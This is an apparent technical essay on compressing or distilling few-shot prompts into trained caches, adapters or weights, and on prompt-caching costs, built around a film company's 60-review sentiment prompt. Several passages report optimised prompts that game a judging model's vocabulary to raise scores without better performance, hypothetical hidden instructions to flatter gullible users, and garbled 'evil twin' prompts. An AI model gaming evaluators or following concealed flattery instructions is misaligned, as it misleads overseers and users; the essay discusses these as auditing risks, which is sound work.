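An effective prompt need not be readable. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024) searched for garbled prompts with the same effect as ordinary ones. They had a model generate 100 outputs from an ordinary prompt, then looked for another prompt that made those outputs as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising an estimate of the KL divergence between the outputs of the two prompts. The search started from GPT-4's guess at the original prompt and replaced tokens, using gradients to choose promising swaps.

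For the prompt "Name two ways to aerate soil", GPT-4's guess was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 from the original. The search found "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", with a divergence of only 3.7. These figures are for whole answers, so they are much larger than those for a single label. Over 100 prompts, the garbled version was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess about 92% of the time. When the researchers penalised unnatural text, the resulting prompts were still closer than GPT-4's guesses 81% of the time, but they were further from the original than the garbled ones in 70% of comparisons.

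The researchers had searched for the garbled prompts using Vicuna, a small open model, but the prompts often worked on other models too. With GPT-4 as the judge, 75 of 100 answers from Google's Gemini Pro got the top mark for answering the original prompt, as did 36 of 100 from Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. These models are old, and current ones may respond differently.

These prompts are less worrying for the argument about readability than they look. They are partly readable, since the one about soil still contains "aerate soil", "ways" and the Hungarian word for "two". More importantly, a reviewer would notice such a prompt immediately and could refuse to use it. The line about the grading script is more dangerous because it reads like a normal instruction. Biddulph and Carroll do not expect GEPA to write gibberish unless someone trains the optimiser to do so.

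Long, repetitive prompts are also hard for people to read. *PrefPO*, research on prompt optimisation by the company Distyl, found that on some tasks one existing optimiser produced prompts of roughly 10,000 characters, while over 34% of the text from another was repetition. Partly to make prompts easier to read, Biddulph and Carroll developed an automatic way to cut instructions that don't contribute to the reward. The film company's prompt is longer still, at about 24,000 characters, but its 60 separate reviews are easier to check than pages of overlapping rules.

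### What examples tell a reader

GEPA's prompts consist mainly of instructions, while a few-shot prompt consists mainly of examples, which are harder to judge. An instruction to count lukewarm reviews as negative contains the rule. The model has to infer the rule from examples, and a person who reads them may infer a different one. An employee could check all 60 labels in an afternoon and still not notice that nearly every negative review happens to be about a sequel. The model might then treat sequels as a sign of a negative review.

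Askell and colleagues listed readability among the advantages of prompts, but their own prompt is a good example of its limits. Two of them wrote its 14 conversations informally, before they had any tests to measure the effect. The assistant in these conversations is always polite, helpful and accurate, but it never has to refuse a dangerous request or resist manipulation. Models given this prompt still often avoided harmful behaviour. They also did better on comparisons designed to test for it, and larger models tended to do better than smaller ones.

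The result was welcome, but a person searching the conversations for a policy on dangerous requests would have found none. A model could infer an unwelcome policy from examples in the same way. The effect of size also weakens the argument that a company can reuse its prompt with a new model. A more capable model may infer more from the same text, so the company has to repeat its tests.

Earlier research found an even weaker link between a prompt's content and its effect. Melamed and colleagues cite the random-label experiments by Min and colleagues, as well as work by Webson and Pavlick (2022), who found that irrelevant text could often replace the instructions in few-shot prompts without reducing performance. The models they tested followed instructions poorly by today's standards, so a current model probably depends more on what the instructions mean.

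Wahi describes a more recent case from a commercial system. An automatic edit to its prompt raised the share of answers whose rationale passed a judging model's evaluation from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had introduced vocabulary favored by the judging model, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Someone reading the new prompt would have seen some technical terms and a much better score. Wahi writes, "Readability does not make behavior transparent". In another incident, corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a prompt, but a line-by-line comparison of the two versions would have revealed that change immediately.

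Turning examples into instructions can make them easier to judge. Xiao and colleagues trained a model to read a set of examples and write a single instruction for the task in one pass. Another model then follows that instruction without any change to its weights. The film company could replace 60 reviews with a shorter paragraph about sarcasm, lukewarm praise and plot summaries, which its staff could argue about. But the paragraph would be one model's interpretation of the examples, and it might leave out distinctions they conveyed.

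Reading a prompt is therefore a good way to find things that should not be in it, such as a wrong label, a customer's name or an instruction to flatter gullible users. It is much less reliable for predicting behaviour, so the company has to run tests whether it keeps the prompt or distils it. I think a stronger reason to keep the examples in the prompt is that the company can change one after a failed test and run the test again within minutes.

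### Cleaning the prompt before distilling it

The two positions are partly compatible. An online commenter on Biddulph and Carroll's paper suggested that a developer could sanitize the optimised prompt first, then save computation by either storing its KV cache or distilling it into the weights. People would then look for exploits while the learned behaviour was still text, and distil only the version they had approved. The film company could likewise correct its labels, test the prompt, distil it and keep the file as a record of what it meant to teach.

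Distillation also passes on to the student any interference that the cleaning misses. The teacher would still favour pseudoscience because of a line about jargon, and the student would learn to favour it even without that line in its prompt. If the developer discovers the problem a month later, deleting the line from the file will not change the student until the next round of training.

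## The case for a trained memory that can be detached

Even if the film company cleans the prompt before distilling it, distillation changes the model, and the company has to train it again whenever someone finds a mistake. The company could avoid this with a detachable memory, which its software would load only for film reviews. If the memory proved faulty, the company would stop loading it, and the model would be the same as before.

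The memory can be a KV cache whose keys and values are trained rather than computed from a text, or a low-rank adapter, which is a set of small matrices added to the model's own. Most of the recent evidence concerns caches.

### How to train a Cartridge

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, consider users who ask many questions about one long text, such as a company's annual report or a patient's medical records. The model has to hold the KV cache of the whole text while it answers. On a single H100 GPU, the peak output of an 8-billion-weight Llama model fell 77-fold when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. The researchers' remedy is to spend computation in advance on a much shorter cache with the same effect, which they call a Cartridge. They make one as follows:

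1. Choose a length p, for example 2,048 positions. The Cartridge will take up as much memory as a prompt of p tokens. Fill it with the keys and values that the model computes for the first p tokens of the text.
2. Cut the text into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens. Show the model a chunk and a generic request to start a conversation about it, for instance by asking for a summary or posing a question. A second copy of the model sees the chunk and the resulting message, and replies.
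3. Run the model on this conversation with the chunk in its window (the teacher) and again with only the Cartridge (the student). Reduce the forward KL divergence between their predictions by adjusting the keys and values in the Cartridge. The model's weights stay frozen, and so does the Cartridge's first position, because training became unstable without this.
4. Save the Cartridge and load it in front of each new query.

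Eyuboglu and colleagues call the second and third steps self-study. They had first tried training the cache to predict the text itself. The model could then recite the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory, but it did poorly on other kinds of questions. Fine-tuning on the text of a prompt fails in a similar way. The cache's starting values also affect accuracy. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about fictional patients, a cache that started from random numbers reached 29.9% accuracy, while one that started from the text's own tokens reached 55.3%.

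### What the memory savings depend on

Eyuboglu and colleagues report that, on average across their benchmarks, Cartridges matched the full text with 38.6 times less memory and 26.4 times the throughput (tokens generated per second). The savings varied by task, from up to tenfold on LongHealth to up to a hundredfold on QASPER, which consists of questions about research papers. On QASPER the researchers measured the probability the model assigned to the reference answers, not how often it answered correctly. The compression methods they compared with Cartridges, which need no such training, began to lose quality at twofold compression.

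In a third benchmark, MTOB, the model translates from Kalamang, a language with little written material, using a textbook. The book is 484,000 tokens long and the model's window holds only 128,000, but self-study can cover the whole book without enlarging the window because it only needs to fit one chunk at a time. With a Cartridge of the whole book, the model scored 11.0 points higher on chrF, a measure of overlap in short strings of characters, than with the first 130,000 tokens of the book. It did about as well as with a 60,000-token version from which people had removed the irrelevant parts.

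The throughput figure assumes many users with different texts, each of which needs a separate cache in GPU memory. The film company has one prompt for all its reviews, so a server can hold one cache and share it between requests. Tenfold compression would shrink that cache from just under 2 gigabytes to about 200 megabytes on the 70-billion-weight model. This would increase throughput, but probably by much less than a factor of 26.

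Training also takes much more computation than reading a prompt once. Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight H100 GPUs to make a good Cartridge for the 8-billion-weight model. They present it as a way to use more computation in advance and less memory later, not as a drop-in replacement for the prompt.

### One Cartridge per document

If a single Cartridge holds a whole collection, changing one document means retraining the whole Cartridge. In *Cartridges at Scale*, Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) therefore gave each document its own Cartridge, but found that separately trained Cartridges do not work well together. On LongHealth, where guessing would give 20%, accuracy was 73.6% with only the relevant patient's Cartridge loaded and 26.0% with all 20 patients' Cartridges loaded.

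They fixed this by loading other patients' Cartridges alongside the relevant one in a quarter of the training examples, so that each Cartridge learned to work with others loaded. Accuracy rose to 79.0% with one Cartridge loaded and 77.8% with all 20.

Eyuboglu and colleagues reported that separately trained Cartridges can be combined, and listed this as an advantage. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) notes that their evidence came from pairs. Loading the Cartridges of two annual reports together worked better than loading just one. Both results could well be right, since two memories interfere with each other less than 20 do. A company that wanted separate memories for sentiment, house style, legal rules and tone should still expect to train them together.

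Hardalov and colleagues also used a stricter baseline for LongHealth, a model that read only the relevant patient's notes. It scored 87.4%, and no Cartridge matched it, even at twofold compression (81.1%). With ten patients' notes in its context window, the model scored only 65.5%. Eyuboglu and colleagues had compared their Cartridges with a model reading ten patients' records, so some of the Cartridges' apparent success may reflect how badly models handle very long prompts. The film company's 6,000-token prompt is short by comparison, so the prompted model would be harder to match.

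How far a text can be compressed depends on its content. Hardalov and colleagues compressed technical support notes a hundredfold with no loss in performance, but for financial reports full of tables, accuracy fell from 66.8% to 62.7% at twofold compression and to 23.0% at hundredfold.

A Cartridge also has to come before the conversation, so if it is loaded only when a user brings up a new document after several turns, the model must recompute the cache of everything said so far.

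### Gist tokens and adapters

An older approach avoids training for each prompt. In *Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens*, Mu, Li and Goodman (2023) trained a model once to compress any instruction. They inserted a special "gist" token between the instruction and the input, and blocked later tokens from attending to the instruction. Information from the instruction could then reach those tokens only through the gist token's keys and values. The model could compress new instructions with no further training, though the initial training changed its weights.

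The best-known result is compression by a factor of 26, but the instructions averaged only 26 tokens, and one gist token replaced them. When Mu and colleagues asked people to compare answers, their LLaMA model did about as well with the gist token as with the full instruction, winning 52.3% of comparisons, but a second model won only 40.6%. *Compressing Many-Shots in In-Context Learning* (2025), which compresses large sets of examples in advance, notes that earlier methods mostly targeted prompts of under 1,000 tokens. The film company's prompt is six times that length.

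Adapters change how the model computes instead of adding positions for it to consult. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain only 131,072 numbers. Training adjusts B and A, and removing them restores W.

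*Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) applies this to skills, written procedures that developers give to AI agents. It trains one adapter per skill on answers the base model produced with the skill's text in its prompt, and loads the adapter when the agent needs the skill. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, consider such training too slow to repeat for every prompt. They trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights, to produce an adapter for an unseen prompt in a single pass.

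In Eyuboglu and colleagues' comparisons, caches did better than adapters of equal size. The best scores on LongHealth were 55.6% for a cache and 47.25% for an adapter, and large adapters also worsened answers on unrelated subjects more than caches did. Gupta, Isola and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *ReasonCACHE*. An adapter changes the value vectors of tokens already in the input, so a short or repetitive input limits how many new directions the adapter can add. A trained cache brings its own value vectors, so only its length limits how many directions it can add. An adapter can add more than a cache if the cache is short and the input is long and varied. Their proof covers what a single attention layer can represent, and does not guarantee that training will find it.

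The two groups of researchers also disagree about how easy trained caches are to use. Eyuboglu and colleagues expect them to work on existing servers with minimal changes, because those servers already manage stored caches, whereas adapters need special infrastructure. Gupta and colleagues write that current software does not natively support trainable caches. Either way, the company needs more control over the model than many commercial interfaces allow.

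### Managing a library of memories

A company with hundreds of distilled prompts needs a way to choose among them. *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats this choice as the main problem. Some earlier methods wrote each new text into the same adapter, so later texts overwrote earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues train a separate adapter for each text. When a query arrives, a search system finds the three or five texts most similar to it, and a small network picks one of their adapters.

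The system then decides whether to use the adapter, since the wrong memory can spoil an answer the base model would have got right. The adapter predicts the first token of the answer. If its probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens, it continues. If they are widely spread, the query is probably unrelated to the text, and the base model answers instead. Switching takes little extra computation because the base model always processes the query, and the adapter is active only while the system generates the answer.

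The film company's code already identifies which requests are film reviews, so it doesn't need most of this. The results also show that adapters can score lower than putting the text in the prompt. SQuAD is a set of questions about short passages, scored here by word overlap with the correct answer. A model with 7 billion weights scored 22.0 without the passage and 85.4 with it. It scored 57.0 with the right adapter and about 46.5 with the adapter the system chose. Searching for the passages and putting their text in the prompt gave 72 to 73.

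Zheng and colleagues concede both this gap and the storage their adapters need. For this model, their rank-64 adapters contain about 161 million parameters, or 320 megabytes at two bytes each. The ordinary KV cache for an average SQuAD passage of 159 tokens would take about 9 megabytes. A memory meant to compress a short text can therefore be much larger than the cache it replaces.

### From documents to examples

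Most of these experiments test whether a memory preserves facts, such as a patient's dose or a figure in a table, but a few-shot prompt mainly conveys how to do a task. The 60 reviews might compress better than a financial report because they probably overlap a great deal in what they teach, though we can't tell from results on documents. Self-study would also need to change, because conversations about the 60 reviews would train the cache to discuss them, and the company wants it to label new ones. Using unlabelled reviews as queries, as Snell and colleagues did, would work better.

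*Efficient LLM Context Distillation* (2024) comes closest to the company's case. The teacher's prompt contains labelled examples of a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and an adapter learns to match the teacher's probabilities without those examples.

*Context Tuning for In-Context Optimization* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) starts with the ordinary KV cache of the examples and trains it to help the model predict their labels. While the model predicts one example's label, it cannot attend to that example's part of the cache, where it could copy the answer. On 26 language tasks, including sentiment analysis, with 16 examples each, this training raised GPT-2's average accuracy from 35.6% with the plain prompt to 44.2% and took about two and a half minutes per task. On a set of harder reasoning tasks, a 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model improved from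 63.1% to 69.1%. The trained cache is as long as the original, so it saves no memory.

Gupta and colleagues do shorten it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their trained cache beat the best few-shot prompt by 44.8 percentage points and used 90% less computation per answer. They used an old model, LLaMA-2, and trained the cache on far more worked solutions than a prompt could hold. The cache did not improve results on harder competition problems.

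Both teams trained the cache on correct answers rather than a prompted model's outputs, so it can outperform the prompt but may also behave differently from it. A company that trusts its labels may well prefer this. The results give less guidance to a company that has tested its prompt carefully and wants the same behaviour at lower cost.

### Easy to remove, hard to read

| | Storage for one prompt | Training for one prompt | Using several together | Removal |
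|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt kept as text | A small file, plus about 2 GB of cache in use for the 60 reviews | None | Put both texts in the window | Delete all of it or any single example |
| Trained KV cache | About 200 MB at tenfold compression | Seconds or minutes for a few examples; half an hour on eight GPUs for a long document | Pairs can work; 20 needed joint training | Stop loading it |
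| Adapter | About 320 MB at rank 64 on a 7-billion-weight model | One training run, or one pass through a hypernetwork | Usually one adapter per query | Stop loading it |
| Distilled base weights | No separate memory, but a copy of the old model for safety | One training run | Distil the prompts together | Restore the old copy |

The cache sizes in the table are for the 70-billion-weight model. A trained cache or adapter works only with the model it was trained on, so the company would have to make a new one whenever it changed models.

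A trained memory is simple to remove only as a whole. If one of the 60 labels is wrong, the company cannot find and correct the corresponding number in a compressed cache. In Lu and colleagues' uncompressed version, each example keeps its own stretch of the cache, so the company could cut out the mislabeled one. Some of that example's influence would probably remain, because the model had read it before computing the starting values for later examples, and training then adjusted all the values together.

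The larger problem, which Hardalov and colleagues acknowledge, is that sensitive information from a document may survive in a Cartridge in ways that are "difficult to audit or redact". They do not know how much of it someone could extract. If the film company's prompt contained a hidden instruction to flatter gullible users, nobody could find that instruction by reading a cache made from the prompt. The original text would be only a partial guide to the cache, as it is to distilled weights.

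In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, an early attempt to examine what a trained cache contains, Diaz (2025) found that training mostly changes the values and barely changes the keys. Diaz replaced the keys of LongHealth Cartridges with keys trained on unrelated texts. With keys from a financial report, an 8-billion-weight Llama model answered 68 of 200 questions correctly, down from 76. With keys from a research paper, a smaller Qwen model dropped from 71 to 57. These results suggest that the values hold most of what is specific to a text, but they don't show what any of the values mean. Gupta and colleagues suggest monitoring how much attention the model gives to a trained cache. This could show the company when the memory affects an answer, but not which instruction the model is following.

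## What a long prompt costs once it is cached

If the film company switches to distilled weights or a detachable memory, it gives up a prompt it can edit, partly to save money. It can save at most what the prompt costs to send, and prompt caching has greatly reduced that cost.

### Operations and memory per token

To process one token, a model with N weights carries out about 2N arithmetic operations, because nearly every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Attention adds to this, and its share grows with the number of tokens already in the window. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the total for one new token as

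2N + 4 × L × Q × D × S

where Q is the number of query heads in each layer, and L, D and S are the layers, vector length and tokens from the formula for the size of the KV cache. The 4 stands for two multiplications and two additions. One pair belongs to the comparison of a query with a key, and the other to the sum of the values.

For the 70-billion-weight Llama model, 2N is 140 billion operations. The model has 80 layers, 64 query heads and vectors of length 128, so attention adds 2.6 million operations for every earlier token. That comes to 16 billion after 6,100 tokens, or 11% of 2N, and would equal 2N after about 53,000 tokens.

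A request with the 60 examples and one new review takes about 9.0 × 10¹⁴ operations if the model processes everything from scratch. The review alone takes 1.4 × 10¹³, which is 64 times fewer. If the server has already cached the keys and values of the examples, the model processes only the 100 tokens of the review, though each token still attends to the examples. This takes 1.56 × 10¹³ operations, only 11% more than the review alone.

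The memory for the examples has also shrunk. Qwen3.8-27B is an open model from August 2026 with 64 layers. According to Qwen, only 16 of them use full attention, with 4 key-value heads and vectors of length 256. The other 48 keep a running state whose size does not depend on the length of the text. At two bytes per number, the cache takes up

2 × 16 × 4 × 256 × 2 = 65,536 bytes per token

*Minima-KV* (2026), a paper on compressing such caches, arrives at the same figure for the previous version of the model. The film company's examples would fill 393 megabytes, a fifth of what they need on the Llama model. vLLM, a project that develops software for running models, puts DeepSeek V4's cache for a million tokens at 9.62 GiB, or roughly 10 kilobytes per token, compared with 83.9 GiB for a model built like its predecessor.

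### The thousandfold estimate of 2022

The best-known estimate of what few-shot prompts cost comes from Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. They compared GPT-3, prompted with 41 examples, with an 11-billion-weight model called T0 that they had tuned for each task. Their tuning method leaves T0's weights alone and trains a few vectors that scale its keys, values and some other intermediate results. One answer took GPT-3 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations and the tuned model 1.1 × 10¹², a ratio of about 1,270. Three factors multiply to give this ratio:

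| | GPT-3 with 41 examples | Tuned T0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 175 billion | 11 billion | 16 |
| Tokens to process | 41 × 98 + 103 = 4,121 | 103 | 40 |
| Operations per weight and token | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last factor comes from T0's design. One half of the model processes the input and the other generates the output, so each token passes through only about half of the weights.

Only the factor of 40 comes from the prompt, and it assumes that GPT-3 reads all 41 examples again for every query. Liu and colleagues mention that caching would cut the compute about 41-fold, but object that GPT-3 would still use far more than T0. The remaining factor of about 32 comes entirely from GPT-3's size and design, so deleting the examples from the prompt would not change it.

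Comparing two different models made sense because T0 did worse with examples in its prompt than without them, so a prompted T0 would have been a weak baseline. The tuned T0 was also more accurate than GPT-3, at 72.4% to 66.6%. This is a strong case for training a small model on a narrow task, but much weaker evidence of what a company would save by distilling a prompt into the model it already uses.

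Caching also increases the number of queries needed before the training saves computation overall. Liu and colleagues put the training for one task at 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, about as many as GPT-3 needs for 20 queries with examples. It took half an hour on one GPU and cost about $2. If GPT-3's examples were cached, the trained model would save only 3.5 × 10¹³ operations per query, and it would take about 780 queries to make up for the training. These figures exclude an earlier training run that gave the vectors their starting values. That run used 200 times as many sequences, but it only has to be done once for all later tasks.

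Liu and colleagues also objected to the memory that caching requires. They calculated that caching 32 examples of 512 tokens each would take over 144 gigabytes on GPT-3. Qwen3.8-27B would need about 1 gigabyte for the same number of tokens. It stores each number in half the space, which accounts for a factor of two, and the rest of the reduction comes from having fewer full-attention layers and far fewer key-value heads.

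### How prompt caching works

The developer puts the fixed text at the start of the prompt and marks its end with a breakpoint. On the first request, the provider's software processes the text up to the breakpoint and stores its keys and values. On later requests, it looks for a stored entry with exactly the same text up to that point. If it finds one, the model processes only the text after the breakpoint. Changing a single character in the first example prevents a match.

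Caching does not change how the model generates its answer, so the company can turn it on without retesting the prompt. The company pays for a cache write when the provider stores the text and for a cache read each time a request reuses it. These charges replace the ordinary input price for those tokens. The table gives the late 2026 terms for the two companies' leading models, taken from Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, OpenAI's corresponding guide, and Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching*, which compares providers' prices.

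| | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary input, per million tokens | $8 | $8 |
| Shortest text that can be cached | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Default lifetime | 5 minutes from the last use | At least 30 minutes from the last use |
| Cache write, per million tokens | $10 (1.25×) | $10 (1.25×) |
| Write with a longer lifetime | $16 (2×) for 1 hour | $20 (2.5×) for 12 hours |
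| Cache read, per million tokens | $0.20 (0.025×) | $0.40 (0.05×) |

On most of OpenAI's other recent models, cache reads cost 10% of the input price. Even at that rate, OpenAI calculates that ten requests with the same prompt cost 2.15 times as much as processing it once, instead of ten times as much. Discounts vary more widely among other providers. In Artificial Analysis' table, DeepSeek charges 2% of its input price for a cache read on V4.1 Flash, while Crusoe, which hosts open models, charges 60% on Qwen3.8-27B, so Crusoe's customers have much more reason to shorten their prompts.

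The minimum length can make a longer prompt cheaper than a short one. Suppose the film company uses GPT-6.2 Astra with only five examples. At 500 tokens they are too short to cache and cost $0.0040 per review. Eleven examples, at 1,100 tokens, would cost $0.00044 once cached. OpenAI gives a formula for the length L at which padding a prompt up to the minimum M starts to pay, over N requests with a read price of r and a write price of w, both as multiples of the input price:

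L = M × ( r + (w − r) / N )

With M = 1,024, r = 0.1, w = 1.25 and ten requests, L is about 220 tokens. As the number of requests grows, L approaches 102 tokens.

Caching also shortens the wait for an answer. When an OpenAI employee compared cached and uncached requests on earlier models, the first token arrived 7% sooner for prompts of 1,024 tokens and 67% sooner for prompts above 150,000. Under Singh's assumptions, the Llama model on a single B200 GPU would take a little under 0.6 seconds to read the film company's 6,100 tokens, and about 0.02 seconds if the examples are cached.

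### The film company's bill

At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, a review costs the following if the company sends the examples uncached, caches them, or leaves them out:

uncached: 6,100 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.0488

cached: (6,000 × $0.20 + 100 × $8) / 1,000,000 = $0.0020

no examples: 100 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.0008

These sums exclude cache writes and the model's output. Writing the 6,000 tokens to the cache costs $0.06, which is negligible if thousands of reviews follow. Output costs $40 per million tokens, so a two-token label adds $0.00008 whichever option the company chooses. But 100 tokens of reasoning before the label would add $0.0040, more than three times the cost of the cached examples.

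For a million reviews, the input costs $48,800 uncached, $2,000 cached and $800 without examples. Distillation could therefore save up to $48,000, but caching alone saves $46,800 of that without any training.

A cheaper model could save more than either. Anthropic recommends Claude Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work such as classification. It costs $0.10 per million input tokens, or $0.01 per million for cache reads.

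| Input for a million reviews | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples uncached | $48,800 | $610 |
| Examples cached | $2,000 | $70 |
| No examples | $800 | $10 |

If Haiku labels reviews well enough with the 60 examples, the company pays $70. With Fable, it would still pay $800 after removing the examples from the prompt. The size of the model matters more than the length of the prompt, as in Liu and colleagues' comparison.

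### How many reviews repay the training

The number of reviews needed to break even on a distillation is its total cost divided by the saving per review. On Fable, that saving is $0.0480 if the prompt would otherwise be uncached and $0.0012 if it would be cached, so with caching it takes 40 times as many reviews to break even.

| Total cost of distillation | Reviews to repay it if the prompt was uncached | Reviews to repay it if the prompt was cached |
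|---|---|---|
| $100 | 2,083 | 83,333 |
| $1,000 | 20,833 | 833,333 |
| $10,000 | 208,333 | 8.3 million |

This calculation uses two assumptions that favour distillation: the company can train Fable's weights, and it pays the same price per token for its own version.

The computation for training may be only a small part of the cost. Thinking Machines Lab charges $0.44 per million tokens to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model (Huynh, 2026, *Tinker Model Pricing*), so training on ten thousand reviews of 100 tokens each would cost 44 cents. Training a large model costs more, and the teacher also has to label the reviews, but people still have to spend time preparing the data and testing the result. If that work cost $5,000, the company would need to process over 4 million reviews before it saved anything compared with a cached prompt.

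The same calculation can be done in operations, which don't depend on prices. Liu and colleagues use an estimate of 6N operations per token for training. Suppose the teacher, with its examples cached, labels 10,000 reviews at 2N operations per token, and the student trains on them once. With the 70-billion-weight Llama model, this takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ operations. The student must then process about 630 reviews to save that many operations compared with an uncached prompt, or about 356,000 compared with a cached one.

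The break-even points differ by a factor of over 500 in operations but only 40 in dollars. Part of the gap between those two factors probably arises because a provider also has to keep the cache in memory and read it, which a count of operations does not include. However, Anthropic does not explain how it sets its prices, and Fable may be built quite differently from Llama.

### What caching does not remove

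The examples still take up space in the context window, though this matters little unless an application combines dozens of such prompts. Cached examples can also count towards a provider's limit on the tokens a customer can send per minute. Anthropic does not count cache reads, but OpenAI counts cached tokens in full, so a company close to its OpenAI limit could process about 60 times as many reviews without the examples.

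Caching does not shorten the decode phase either, because the server still reads the examples' keys and values at every step. Singh writes the number of bytes that a server reads per step as

N × w + b × K × S

where w is the number of bytes per weight, b the number of requests the server handles at once (the batch), K the number of bytes of KV cache per token and S the length of each request. The server reads the weights once for the whole batch but reads a separate cache for each request. Sharing the examples' cache between requests saves storage and the initial processing, but in this formula it does not reduce the reading.

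The Llama model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the examples take up just under 2 gigabytes per request. At about 71 simultaneous requests, the server reads as much data for the examples as for the weights. If reading from memory limits the speed, each step at 128 requests takes about 2.7 times as long with the examples as without them. Since all the requests use the same examples, software could in principle read them once for the whole batch, as it does with the weights, but Singh's formula does not account for this.

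The film company would hardly notice the difference, because its model writes only a token or two per review. The difference would matter if the prompt's examples led the model to write a page of reasoning, which might take a thousand steps for each answer. A shorter trained cache would reduce this reading too.

### When the cache misses

Caching saves nothing if the entry has expired by the time the next request arrives. In fact the company then pays more than it would without caching, because a write costs 1.25 times the ordinary price. At Fable's prices, a review that triggers a new write costs $0.0608 instead of $0.0488. For caching to be worthwhile, the share h of requests that find the cache has to satisfy

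(1 − h) × 1.25 + h × 0.025 < 1

so h must exceed about 20%. If reviews arrive at random, one every 22 minutes on average is enough to reach that share within the five-minute lifetime. With one every five minutes on average, 63% of requests find the cache, and the average cost per review is $0.024, about half the uncached price but twelve times what it would be if every request found the cache.

A million reviews a year is about two a minute. If they arrived at random times throughout the year, the cache would expire around 75 times, and rewriting it would cost less than $5 in total. Real traffic slows at night, but a few extra writes a day would add at most a few hundred dollars a year. Sparse traffic is a problem mainly for small customers, who also have few requests over which to spread the cost of training.

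Heavy traffic can cause misses as well. OpenAI stores each cache on one machine, and above roughly 15 requests per minute it may send some requests to other machines, which have to process the prompt themselves the first time. One customer using an earlier model raised its cache hit rate from 60% to 87% by labelling related requests so that they went to the same machine. OpenAI's newer models handle this automatically.

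More often, the prompt itself changes. Adding a timestamp at the top or shuffling the examples prevents the cache from being used. If the company selected the 60 most similar examples for each new review, it would almost never send the same prompt twice. If the cache breakpoint comes after the new review, the company pays to write 6,100 tokens every time and never reads them back. OpenAI's default setting puts it there, so the film company would have to place its own breakpoint after the examples.

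OpenAI describes a deployment much like the film company's, in which a model uses a fixed set of labelled examples to judge whether users were satisfied with a chatbot. About 70% of the model's input tokens came from the cache. The film company could reach at most 98%, because each new review is not in the cache.

### What distilled weights cost to keep

The break-even table includes only one distillation, but the company may need more. If it processes a million reviews a year and edits its examples every month, each version of the student handles about 83,000 reviews and saves $100 compared with a cached prompt. Each new distillation would have to cost less than $100 to save money. If the company kept using the prompt, the same edit would cost six cents for a new cache write, plus the tests.

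Having to distil again for each new base model can also delay savings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model costs $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for Fable 5.1. A company that had distilled its examples into Fable 5.1 would have to pay for more training before it got the lower price. By comparison, the film company's cached input costs only $2,000 a year at that price.

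Separate weights can also be more expensive to run. Suppose the company has its own servers and uses the 70-billion-weight Llama model for both film reviews and customers' emails. Distilling the examples into a second copy of the model removes a 2-gigabyte cache but takes another 140 gigabytes of memory. The servers also have to read both sets of weights at each step, because a review and an email can no longer share a batch. The extra reading outweighs what the company saves on the examples unless more than 71 reviews are in progress at once. The company avoids this extra expense if its servers handle only film reviews.

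A small add-on avoids most of the duplication. Liu and colleagues' vectors take up 4.2 megabytes per task, so vectors for 10,000 tasks need about as much disk space as T0. They designed the method to let requests for different tasks run in the same batch.

Distillation is therefore most likely to be worth the money for a company that runs its own model, has a prompt that rarely changes, and either handles very large volumes or needs long answers. The film company, which buys access to a model and wants one-word labels, would save at most $1,200 a year. That saving alone would hardly justify the training, so the decision depends much more on whether the examples in the prompt do any harm.

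## Whether examples in the prompt disturb unrelated answers

Examples in a prompt can do three kinds of harm, which are often conflated even though the evidence for each is quite different. They can lower accuracy on their own task, so that the model labels film reviews worse than it would without them. They can disturb a different task, such as handling a customer's refund email that follows the 60 reviews in the same request. They can also shift the model's general conduct, so that it gives reckless advice on subjects the examples never mention. Only the second and third count as interference, which means a change in answers to queries the prompt was not meant for.

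### How examples could do harm

Some harm could come from the way attention works. The shares that a token assigns to the text before it add up to one, so the rest of the text loses whatever the examples receive. Suppose a 100-token email follows the 6,000 tokens of examples. If each email token scores d higher than each example token, the examples' combined share is

6,000 / (6,000 + 100 × eᵈ)

With d = 5, an email token gets 148 times as much attention as an example token, but the examples together still get 29% of the attention. Their share falls to 1% when d is about 8.7.

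Examples can draw a large share of attention without harming the answer, because their value vectors may barely change it. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured how much of the final token's attention went to the examples and found no correlation with whether they helped. In Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, the examples received 72% of this attention, and accuracy rose by 26 percentage points.

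Harm could also come from what the model infers. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, describe a prompted model as averaging over hypotheses. For a query x after a set of examples D, the probability of an answer y is roughly

p(y | x, D) ≈ Σₕ p(y | x, h) · q(h | D)

where h is a hypothesis about what the text calls for, and q(h | D) is the weight the model gives it after reading the examples. Qiu and colleagues offer this as a way to explain their results, not as an account of what happens inside each layer.

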